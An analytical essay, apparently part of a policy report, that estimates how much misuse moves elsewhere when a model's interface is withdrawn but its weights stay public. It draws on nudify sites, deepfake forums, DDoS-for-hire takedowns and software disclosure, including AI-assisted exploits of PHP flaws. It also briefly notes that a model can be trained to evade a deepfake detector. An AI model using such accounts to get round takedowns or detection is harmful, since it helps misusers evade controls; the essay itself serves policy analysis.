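DeepNude, an app that turned photos of clothed women into fake nudes, appeared in 2019. Its makers withdrew it within days of the first press coverage and acknowledged that copies would keep circulating. The app ran on the buyer's own computer, so the withdrawal mainly ended sales rather than closing a hosted service, and every copy already sold kept working. Other people soon posted versions of the software online.

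In 2020 Sensity, a company that tracked deepfakes, reported on a Telegram bot that seemed to use DeepNude's code. People had used it to make fake nudes of more than 100,000 women. The bot was easier to use than the original, because a user only had to send it a photo, which shows that a copied tool can return in a more convenient form than the one its makers withdrew. The withdrawal may have kept many people from using DeepNude in the meantime, but there are no counts of users before and after, so the displacement rate is unknown.

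Lakatos reports that some later nudify sites have shut down after legal action, regulation and moderation by platforms, but that the industry as a whole has adapted. Indicator found that the main address of one site, Clothoff, had 1.98 million visits in October 2025, more than twice its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025. Total visits to the leading sites barely grew, so some of Clothoff's new visitors probably came from other sites.

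Moving to another nudify site takes little effort because these sites advertise, so someone whose usual site has closed may see a replacement without looking for one. Indicator counted at least 9,156 advertisements for 11 of these tools on Facebook and Instagram in the autumn of 2025. Withdrawn chatbots rarely have competitors that advertise what the developer was trying to prevent, so closing a nudify site probably causes more displacement than a typical interface withdrawal would.

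MrDeepfakes, a site where people shared, requested and sold sexual deepfakes, closed in early May 2025 after a company it depended on cut off service. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured activity on 4chan and two sites they don't name. They estimated what would have happened without the closure by combining trends from other pornographic sections of the same sites, which they assumed the closure hadn't affected. They compared this estimate with what people posted in the 23 weeks after the closure.

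Activity in the main deepfake sections rose on all three sites. The first unnamed site had on average 737 more posts a week than expected and 111 more newly active contributors. The second site's section for AI-generated images had 103 more posts and 11 more contributors, but its sections for fakes and celebrities showed no significant change. 4chan's board for sexual requests had about 3,300 more posts a week. This result is the least certain, because with so few boards to compare, chance alone could produce it one time in ten. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read a sample of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan board and found that 86% asked for deepfakes.

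These increases are too large to be explained mainly by displaced MrDeepfakes users. MrDeepfakes had about 48,700 posts over seven years, or around 130 a week. If every contributor had moved to the first unnamed site and kept posting at that rate, they would explain less than a fifth of the increase there. This comparison is rough, because MrDeepfakes' final rate may have been higher and a post on one site can contain much more than a post on another. Still, most of the increase there must have had other causes, such as better image generators or new people taking an interest.

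Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also can't separate the effect of MrDeepfakes' closure from that of the US House of Representatives passing the Take It Down Act a week earlier, so they treat the two as one event. The act makes it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes without consent. Activity on the first site had already started rising in mid-March, around the time websites had to comply with new rules under the UK's Online Safety Act. The study is good evidence that closing a major forum didn't reduce deepfake sharing on these three sites. It can't show what share of MrDeepfakes' users moved, or whether the total across all sites would have been higher had the forum stayed open.

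MrDeepfakes was itself a replacement. It opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfakes community in 2018.

### DeepSeek's suspensions and the replacement demos

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025 and offered it through a free app and website. At the end of that month, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. In February DeepSeek suspended new downloads in South Korea after that country's privacy regulator raised concerns, but people who already had the app could keep using it. New downloads resumed there in late April, and the weights stayed public throughout.

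These cases are closer to interface withdrawal than Grok's, because people could still get the same model elsewhere. But the regulators were worried about what DeepSeek did with users' data, not about what the model wrote. People who switched to a copy on their own computer stopped sending data to DeepSeek, which solved the regulators' problem. In the formula, m would be close to 0 for that harm, so a high displacement rate would do no damage. Switching would do little to reduce harms that come from the model's answers, such as false medical advice.

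Outsiders can also bring back a closed demo, as Alpaca-LoRA's page roughly did for Alpaca within two weeks. Galactica's listing in Microsoft's Azure catalogue gives only the latest possible date for its return, and that catalogue served programmers more than the public. Neither case has visitor numbers for the original and the replacement, so the best evidence on how many users a replacement attracts comes from a different kind of service.

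### Police takedowns of DDoS-for-hire sites

A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Launching one used to take technical skill, but websites called booters now sell attacks to people without it, often for $10 to $20 a month. Many of the buyers are teenagers trying to knock opponents out of online games. The source code of many booters has leaked, so a skilled person can set up a new one after the police close another. A booter's customer needs only a web page, much like someone who uses a hosted AI model instead of running the weights.

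Researchers can count DDoS attacks much more easily than AI misuse. They run decoy computers that attackers try to use to amplify their traffic, and those computers record each attempt. Many booters, the services that sell these attacks, also publish a running total to impress customers.

*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues) used both sources to measure the effect of police action up to early 2019. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) did the same for two larger rounds of closures that began in December 2022. Both studies compared the number of attacks with the number expected from earlier trends and the time of year.

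| Date | What closed | Fall in recorded attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | The section of HackForums, a hacking forum, that advertised booters | 30% | 13 weeks |
| April 2018 | Webstresser, a large booter | 21% | 3 weeks |
| December 2018 | 15 web addresses, which took seven booters offline | 32% | 10 weeks |
| December 2022 | 49 web addresses of 48 booters | 20–40% | About 6 weeks at most |
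| May 2023 | 13 web addresses of 11 booters | No significant fall | None |

Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019) also measured the effect of the December 2018 closures, in *DDoS Hide & Seek*. They studied traffic passing through a major internet exchange and two internet providers, and found only a temporary reduction in attacks. One booter was soon back at a new address. Collier and colleagues point out that this fall was smaller than the one they found themselves, perhaps because Kopp's team studied only a few months and so couldn't account for seasonal changes.

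Replacements appeared fastest after the 2022 closures. Of the 48 booters, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours, usually at a very similar address. The closed addresses had drawn 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day, but their replacements settled at about 5,000. Vu and colleagues estimate that traffic fell by 80–90%, even though operators announced the new addresses to their customers on Telegram.

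Attacks recovered anyway, because customers had other booters to choose from. The police had closed about half of those operating, and the two biggest survived both rounds of closures. About a quarter of the internet addresses that visited one closed booter also visited at least one other, so many customers already knew of alternatives. Vu and colleagues think new booters also picked up some of the demand.

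Their figures give a rough estimate of how many attacks moved. By the booters' own counts, weekly attacks fell 18% after the first round, from about 55 million to 45 million. The two biggest booters accounted for over half of all reported attacks. If that was already true before the closures, the closed sites had accounted for less than half, so at least 36% of the closed sites' attacks must have stopped and at most 64% moved elsewhere straight away. The total recovered within about six weeks, so other attacks had replaced nearly all of those that stopped, though new customers may have launched some of them.

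All 11 booters returned after the second round, half of them within two days. Visits to the sites that had come back after the first round dropped by 70% but recovered within two weeks. Vu and colleagues take this as a sign that a smaller, more committed group of users remained by then. They argue in *Taking Down Booters* (2025), a Light Blue Touchpaper blog post about the research, that turning booters from casual tools for teenagers into niche services for committed criminals "would be a win" in itself. The Hacker News (2026) reported that police seized 53 more addresses in April 2026.

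In two smaller cases, people lost only part of their access. The HackForums closure left the booters running but removed the place where many customers found them, and attacks stayed lower for longer than after any of the seizures. A replacement forum opened a few months later and had almost 800 members when it closed in April 2018. Collier and colleagues also cite a study of a booter called vDOS, whose accounts PayPal cut off. Only 11% of the customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin, although the service hadn't changed. Some of the other 89% may have gone to another booter, but most of the PayPal customers left vDOS over a modest inconvenience.

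### Where the DDoS comparison fails

Authorities accompanied the booter closures with legal threats that a model developer doesn't make. In December 2022 US authorities charged six people, and British police arrested an 18-year-old. The UK's National Crime Agency set up fake booters that warned anyone who registered, and officers visited some of those who did. On HackForums, members became less likely to describe booters as legal and more likely to worry about arrest.

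These threats can reduce attacks even when no service closes. When a British court sentenced a 19-year-old for his part in vDOS in December 2017, no booter went offline, but attacks ran 24% below the expected level for three weeks. Around the same time, the National Crime Agency began buying Google ads telling people who searched for booters that DDoS attacks were illegal. Attacks on UK targets stopped growing for about six months, while attacks on US targets kept rising. Someone who finds Gemma gone from AI Studio has no reason to fear the police, so displacement could be higher after an interface withdrawal than these figures suggest.

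The time of year may also make the closures look more effective than they were. The police acted in mid-December in both 2018 and 2022, and attacks often dip around Christmas. Vu and colleagues therefore treat their estimate for 2022 as an upper limit.

The police also closed many booters at once, whereas a developer closes one page. A person who loses that page can switch to any other chatbot, including hosted copies of the same model. This again suggests more displacement after an interface withdrawal than after the booter closures.

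But the booter figures are almost certainly too high for honest users. Booter operators wanted their customers back and told them where to go, while a developer that withdraws an interface has no reason to direct people to other copies. Everyone who pays a booter intends to attack someone, whereas most chatbot users have no harmful purpose.

### How much misuse moves

If people who lose an AI model's interface behave like the users in these cases, the displacement rate depends more on whether someone else hosts the model or a similar one than on how many of them can run the weights.

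The number of users who move to another service can understate how much of the harm continues. Booters (websites that sell denial-of-service attacks) that reopened after being shut down lost most of their visitors, but the total number of attacks recovered.

None of these studies measured displacement after a developer closed its own interface and left the weights available. The ranges below are therefore judgements, based on imperfect parallels, of the share of misuse or of accidental harm that continues by another route.

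| Type of user | Cautious range for the displacement rate | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Honest users misled by the model | 0–10%, counting only the same model | No direct measurement; they have little reason to look for another copy |
| Casual misusers | 10–65% in the first weeks, and possibly close to 100% later | PayPal customers at the low end, attacks from closed booters at the high end |
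| Determined misusers | 80–100% | All 11 booters returned after May 2023, with no significant fall in attacks |

The range for honest users would be much higher if it included other chatbots.

The range for casual misusers is wide because it depends heavily on what else is available. The low end fits a model with unusual abilities or unusually weak filters that nobody else hosts. The high end fits nudify sites, whose competitors advertise to the same people. The estimate may also need to rise over time, since most of the booter closures reduced attacks for weeks rather than years.

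The low end of the range for determined misusers is 80% because some of them give up. Nearly half of the booters that police closed in December 2022 never came back, and a few of their operators tried to sell their code or looked for ordinary programming work. Fear of arrest probably explains part of that, so the figure is likely to be nearer 100% when a developer only closes a web page.

A developer could narrow these ranges with a method Vu and colleagues used. After seizing the booters, the police redirected visitors to a page that recorded each visit, so the researchers could see how many people came back and which other closed sites they tried. A developer that withdraws a demo could put up a similar page and ask third-party hosts how much their traffic for the same model grew in the following weeks.

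## What software vulnerability disclosure has taught

Security researchers have argued for decades about how much to publish when they find a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone break into a program or crash it. A model developer faces a similar choice. A description of the flaw helps the people fixing it, but attackers can also use it to find the flaw. Experience suggests that withholding an easy-to-use attack tool stops many unskilled attackers when the tool is hard to build. A chat page for a published model is easy to build, so closing one should achieve less.

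### The dispute over disclosure

Supporters of secrecy would report a flaw only to the vendor (the company or project responsible for the program), or to nobody. Their best argument is that attackers can't use a flaw they don't know about. A public warning reaches criminals the same day, but many computers stay vulnerable for months or years, even after the vendor issues a patch (an update that removes the flaw).

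Supporters of full disclosure want every detail of a flaw published immediately. Many of them gathered on Bugtraq, a mailing list that started in 1993, when researchers often complained that vendors ignored private reports. They argue that criminals may already know about a flaw, in which case secrecy keeps only the victims ignorant. Once users know, they can switch off the program or protect it, and the vendor has to explain why it hasn't fixed the flaw.

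Most researchers now practise coordinated disclosure, a compromise between secrecy and immediate publication. They report a flaw privately to the vendor and publish it once a patch is ready or a deadline passes. Google's Project Zero team, for example, normally gives vendors 90 days. Defenders get a head start, and the vendor can't delay forever. But someone may leak the flaw or find it independently during the wait.

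A researcher can also describe a flaw but keep the attack code private. Stefan Esser did this in 2004 with a flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, because he thought the flaw was too critical for him to release his code. *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities* (2026), by the security research company Calif, reports that two commercial firms later wrote their own attack code and also kept it private. Withholding the code didn't stop well-equipped experts from writing their own, but everyone else needed similar skill to do the same.

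### From a description to a tool

What a researcher publishes can range from a warning to a finished weapon, and each item has a rough counterpart in AI:

| Item | What it contains | Who can attack with it | Rough counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | A description of the flaw and the affected versions | People who can write their own attack code | A paper explaining how to build a model |
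| Proof of concept | Code showing that the flaw is real, often only on a test machine | People who can adapt the code to real targets | Training code |
| Working exploit | Code that succeeds against ordinary targets | People who can install and run it | Published weights |
| Packaged tool | An exploit behind a menu or web form | Almost anyone | A hosted interface |

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) explain that publication most helps attackers who have enough skill to use the material but not enough to have produced it themselves. They call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone", and who falls within it depends on the item published. A scientific insight helps capable groups that couldn't quite have reached it alone. Model weights help people who can't afford the training. Ready-made attack code extends the zone to "script kiddies",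 who run other people's programs without understanding them.

On this account, closing a chat page affects only the least capable people, who could use the page but not the weights. This is consistent with the closure hindering casual misuse more than determined misuse.

The analogy is weaker in two respects. First, a packaged attack tool usually runs on the attacker's own computer, where nobody can filter its use, while a chat page runs on the developer's. A DDoS-for-hire website is closer to a chat page in that way. Second, Esser published the description and withheld the exploit, which was the hard part, whereas a developer that closes its chat page has already published the hard part, the weights, and withholds only an interface that a competent programmer can replace in an afternoon.

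### Attacks after publication

Economists and information-systems researchers have tested whether disclosure leads to more attacks. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, used records from the Honeynet Project, whose members run decoy computers that log attempted break-ins. They compared attacks on secret flaws, public flaws without a patch, and flaws with a patch.

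Arora and colleagues found that the patched flaws attracted the most attacks on average. When a vendor patched a flaw that the public hadn't known about, attacks spiked and then declined. One likely reason is that a patch discloses the flaw, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed. Anyone who hasn't installed the patch is then worse off than before.

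The study examines the effect of information about flaws, but it doesn't isolate the effect of making them easier to exploit. It groups flaws by whether they were public and patched, not by whether anyone had published a convenient tool. Some of the attacks on the decoys probably came from packaged tools, but the comparison can't show how many would have happened without those tools.

Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared flaws that researchers had disclosed in full with flaws disclosed through limited channels. After full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached more potential targets, and the first attack was likely to come sooner. But according to a course summary from Temple University, the total volume of attacks didn't change. More of the attacks came early, and the flaw stopped being useful to attackers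 sooner.

In this study, limited disclosure gave defenders more time but did not reduce the number of attacks. In software security, defenders can use that time to install patches, which may explain why attacks reached a smaller share of targets. But the comparison again does not separate the effect of information from that of convenience. A full disclosure can include a detailed explanation, attack code or both, so either could have made attacks spread faster.

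Studies of public exploit code come closest to testing the effect of convenience, but the code is often a poor measure of it. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that researchers at the security firm VulnCheck had reviewed more than 17,800 public proofs of concept and write-ups by mid-August. The most common reason they rejected a GitHub project was that it contained no exploit code. AI-written fakes had also become common for well-publicised flaws. A Substack post by Sanabria relays research by the company Root Evidence suggesting that public proofs of concept are a poor indicator of whether criminals have a working exploit.

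Even a strong link between public exploit code and attacks would be hard to interpret, because researchers prefer to write exploits for the same flaws that attackers prefer, those in popular software. A flaw with public code might therefore attract more attacks even if no attacker used the code. The best test would compare flaws that are equally attractive to attackers and equally well described but differ in whether a working tool is available. None of these studies does that, though events in October 2026 came fairly close to such a comparison.

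### More flaws, but relatively few attacks

*2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the main public register of software flaws had added more than 100,000 entries in 2026 by 18 November. That is more than twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI and found that the share of flaws attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%, according to a November report by the French technology site Clubic.

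If the total number of flaws doubles and the share that is exploited stays the same, the number of exploited flaws doubles too. At 1.4%, 50,000 flaws would include 700 exploited ones, and 100,000 would include 1,400.

Other counts show slower growth. Cisco Talos researchers found that published flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37% (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). On those figures, the ratio of new exploited flaws to new published ones fell by about a third. Microsoft's October release covered 1,415 flaws, and attackers had exploited one of them.

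Both numbers in such a ratio are unreliable. The tracking site Zero Day Clock does not divide exploited flaws by published ones, partly because more organisations can now register flaws, which raises the total even if software is no worse. The government's list of exploited flaws is also incomplete. In November 2026, VulnCheck set up decoys running OpenEMR, a free medical records system, and recorded more than 1,000 attacks on eight flaws in 23 days. Baines (2026) noted in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* that none of the eight was on the list.

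The figures show that publishing a flaw seldom leads to a known attack. But attackers may ignore most flaws because they are minor or affect software that few people use, so this only weakly supports withholding tools. When attackers want to use a flaw, they tend to move fast. The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation began within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). The first attacks on the OpenEMR decoys came within a day.

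### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The clearest recent example of a public flaw without a convenient exploit is PHP2Shell, a pair of bugs in PHP that could let a stranger run commands on a web server. About 70% of websites use PHP. Researchers noticed the bugs in 2024 but left them unfixed because nobody could see how to exploit them (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*). In 2026 Calif built working exploits with AI's help and told the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language. The plan was to get patches to the largest web hosts before publishing them on 21 October.

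Details of the flaws leaked before the planned announcement, according to *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026). *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October. Whittaker nevertheless judges that the embargo "largely held". The accounts are compatible if a few people learned of the flaws early but most attackers didn't learn how to exploit them.

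Once the patches were out, everyone could study them. The internet company Cloudflare counted millions of attempted attacks, but officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan said none had worked, Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* on 22 October.

On the same day, more than 41 million PHP services on the internet were running affected versions and only about 1 million were running a fixed one, according to *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability* (Greig, 2026). Patching therefore can't explain why so many attempts failed. The main obstacle was a standard protection that shuffles where a program keeps things in memory, so attack code that works on a test machine usually fails on a real server. Most of the public proofs of concept couldn't get past it. Calif and another security company, Trail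 of Bits, had working exploits but hadn't released them, Sanabria wrote.

Attackers kept trying, and by the morning of 26 October one group of decoys had logged more than 50,000 requests from over 600 addresses in 70 countries. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported still no widespread exploitation. A researcher at Perplexity recorded 35 successful attacks on his own decoys, but he had configured them to make the attack easier.

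Skilled attackers got further. Greig (2026) reported on 29 October, in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, that the security company Dream had found 24 compromised firewalls, most of them attacked on 23 and 24 October. The attackers, whom Dream believes to be Chinese, had written their own exploit for one make of firewall. They started with about 19,000 devices, narrowed these to 240 suitable targets, and concentrated on two that appeared to belong to an organisation linked to the US government.

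This is the best evidence in the disclosure record that ease of use matters separately from information. Everyone could study the same patches, and tens of millions of servers were still vulnerable. People who relied on public code mostly failed, while a capable team had its own exploit within about three days. Withholding working exploits seems to have held back casual attackers but not determined ones.

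This is still only one case, and these flaws were unusually hard to exploit. Some successful attacks may also have gone unnoticed, because an attacker who installs a hidden way back into a server may not use it for months.

### When AI can write the exploit

Withholding an exploit helps less if an AI model can write one from the advisory. Google's threat researchers think attackers may be using AI to compare program versions, read patches and advisories, and adapt proofs of concept. Greig (2026) reported in *Google* that they counted 141 newly disclosed and exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. They attributed the rise mainly to attackers turning high-risk flaws into attacks faster, rather than to a surge in flaws that vendors hadn't known about.

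Defenders seem to have gained more so far. Poireault (2026) reports in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* that a VulnCheck researcher said in July that AI was helping people find vulnerabilities more than exploit them, and that attackers had used just 1% of the flaws AI had discovered. Many of those flaws were new, though, so the percentage could rise as attackers have more time to exploit them.

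The PHP case supports both views. AI helped Calif exploit bugs that experts had dismissed two years earlier. After the patches came out, much of the security industry spent heavily on AI for most of a week trying to reproduce that result, yet reliable mass exploitation still hadn't appeared. The attackers Dream studied had installed Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and used the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi, but they also showed considerable skill and preparation.

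Withholding an exploit still seems worthwhile when a flaw is hard to exploit, but it delays attackers less as models improve. Open-weight models such as GLM-5.3 can already write some working exploits. For a flaw that is easy to exploit, like some of those in OpenEMR, the delay may now be less than a day.

A model whose chat page has closed is much more like a software flaw that is easy to exploit than one that is hard to exploit, because free programs and AI agents have already removed most of the skill needed to run the model. If closing the page still stops casual misuse, it will be more because people lack interest and hardware than because they lack skill.

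### Harms without a patch

AI developers borrowed from this debate early. OpenAI called its staged release of GPT-2 an experiment in "responsible disclosure", an older name for coordinated disclosure. OpenAI's critics used the same analogy. One of the two graduates who recreated GPT-2 told Shevlane and Dafoe that security researchers often delay publication by only about a month, whereas OpenAI was taking several. Researchers at the University of Washington defended publishing Grover, their model for writing fake news, by arguing that defenders need to study an attack to stop it.

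Shevlane and Dafoe reply that this argument depends on flaws being easy to fix, as they are in software but not in many other fields. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw entirely, and computers can install it automatically. Attackers also have a good chance of finding a software flaw themselves, so keeping it secret protects users less. Under those conditions, publication usually helps defenders more than attackers.

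They contrast this with a discovery about locks. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which would have meant replacing locks by hand in buildings worldwide. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, though he was following the customs of his own field.

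Many misuses of AI, like flaws in physical locks, are harder to fix than software flaws. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The attack worked because people recognise one another by voice, and no software update can change that. Detection software might help, but it would have to listen to private calls and would sometimes flag genuine ones. A model's makers can also train it to evade a detector. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

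They may overstate how easy software is to repair. Just after the PHP patches came out, about 98% of the services in the count above were still running affected versions. Some social harms also have partial remedies. A company can require staff to call back on a known number before sending money, and a platform can block sexual images of real people for all its users at once. The difference between software and society is therefore one of degree, but it is large for a deepfake that has already spread among a victim's classmates.

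The analogy works best when people misuse a model to attack software, because the model finds ordinary flaws that maintainers can patch during a delay. Deepfakes, scams and false allegations have no equivalent patch, so potential victims are no better protected when the delay ends.

The delay can still reduce total harm if there is less casual misuse while a page is closed, even if misuse later returns to its old level. The attackers Mitra and Ransbotham studied seem to have made up later for the attacks they didn't launch at first, but a teenager who can't make a fake nude this week may never make it.

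Accidental harm needs a different remedy. In an appendix on unintended harm, Shevlane and Dafoe point out that the danger comes from a defect in the technology itself, so the main remedy is to fix the technology. If a model invents accusations, its developer can correct the model or filter its answers, but can do so for every user only on its own service. Downloaded copies are like the unpatched PHP servers, except that most will never receive an automatic update.

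### Lessons for a developer closing a page

The oldest argument for keeping vulnerabilities secret is that attackers can't use what they don't have. This argument applies poorly to withdrawing a model's interface, because the weights are already public. The lesson that convenience increases misuse is more relevant, but only to casual misuse, and only until someone else hosts a public interface for the model.

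Coordination may be the most useful practice to copy. The people handling the PHP flaws gave patches to the biggest web hosts first, because patching a few large hosts protected many websites. A developer about to close a model's public page could warn the companies that host the model and send them any filter it has written. Otherwise, users who leave the page may move to hosts that don't know about the problem.

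A developer could also publish the equivalent of a security advisory, which would name the affected versions, describe the fault and suggest a remedy, such as blocking questions about named people. In its notice about the Galactica demo, Meta did not tell people running the model which subjects produced the worst errors or how to reduce them.

Such a notice would also reach people who want to misuse the model, which raises the old dispute again. A frank description of a model that makes false statements gives them little they could use. But if a model turns out to be unexpectedly good at writing malware, the notice would advertise the weights to the people most likely to abuse them, and the developer would do better to warn hosts and software maintainers privately first.
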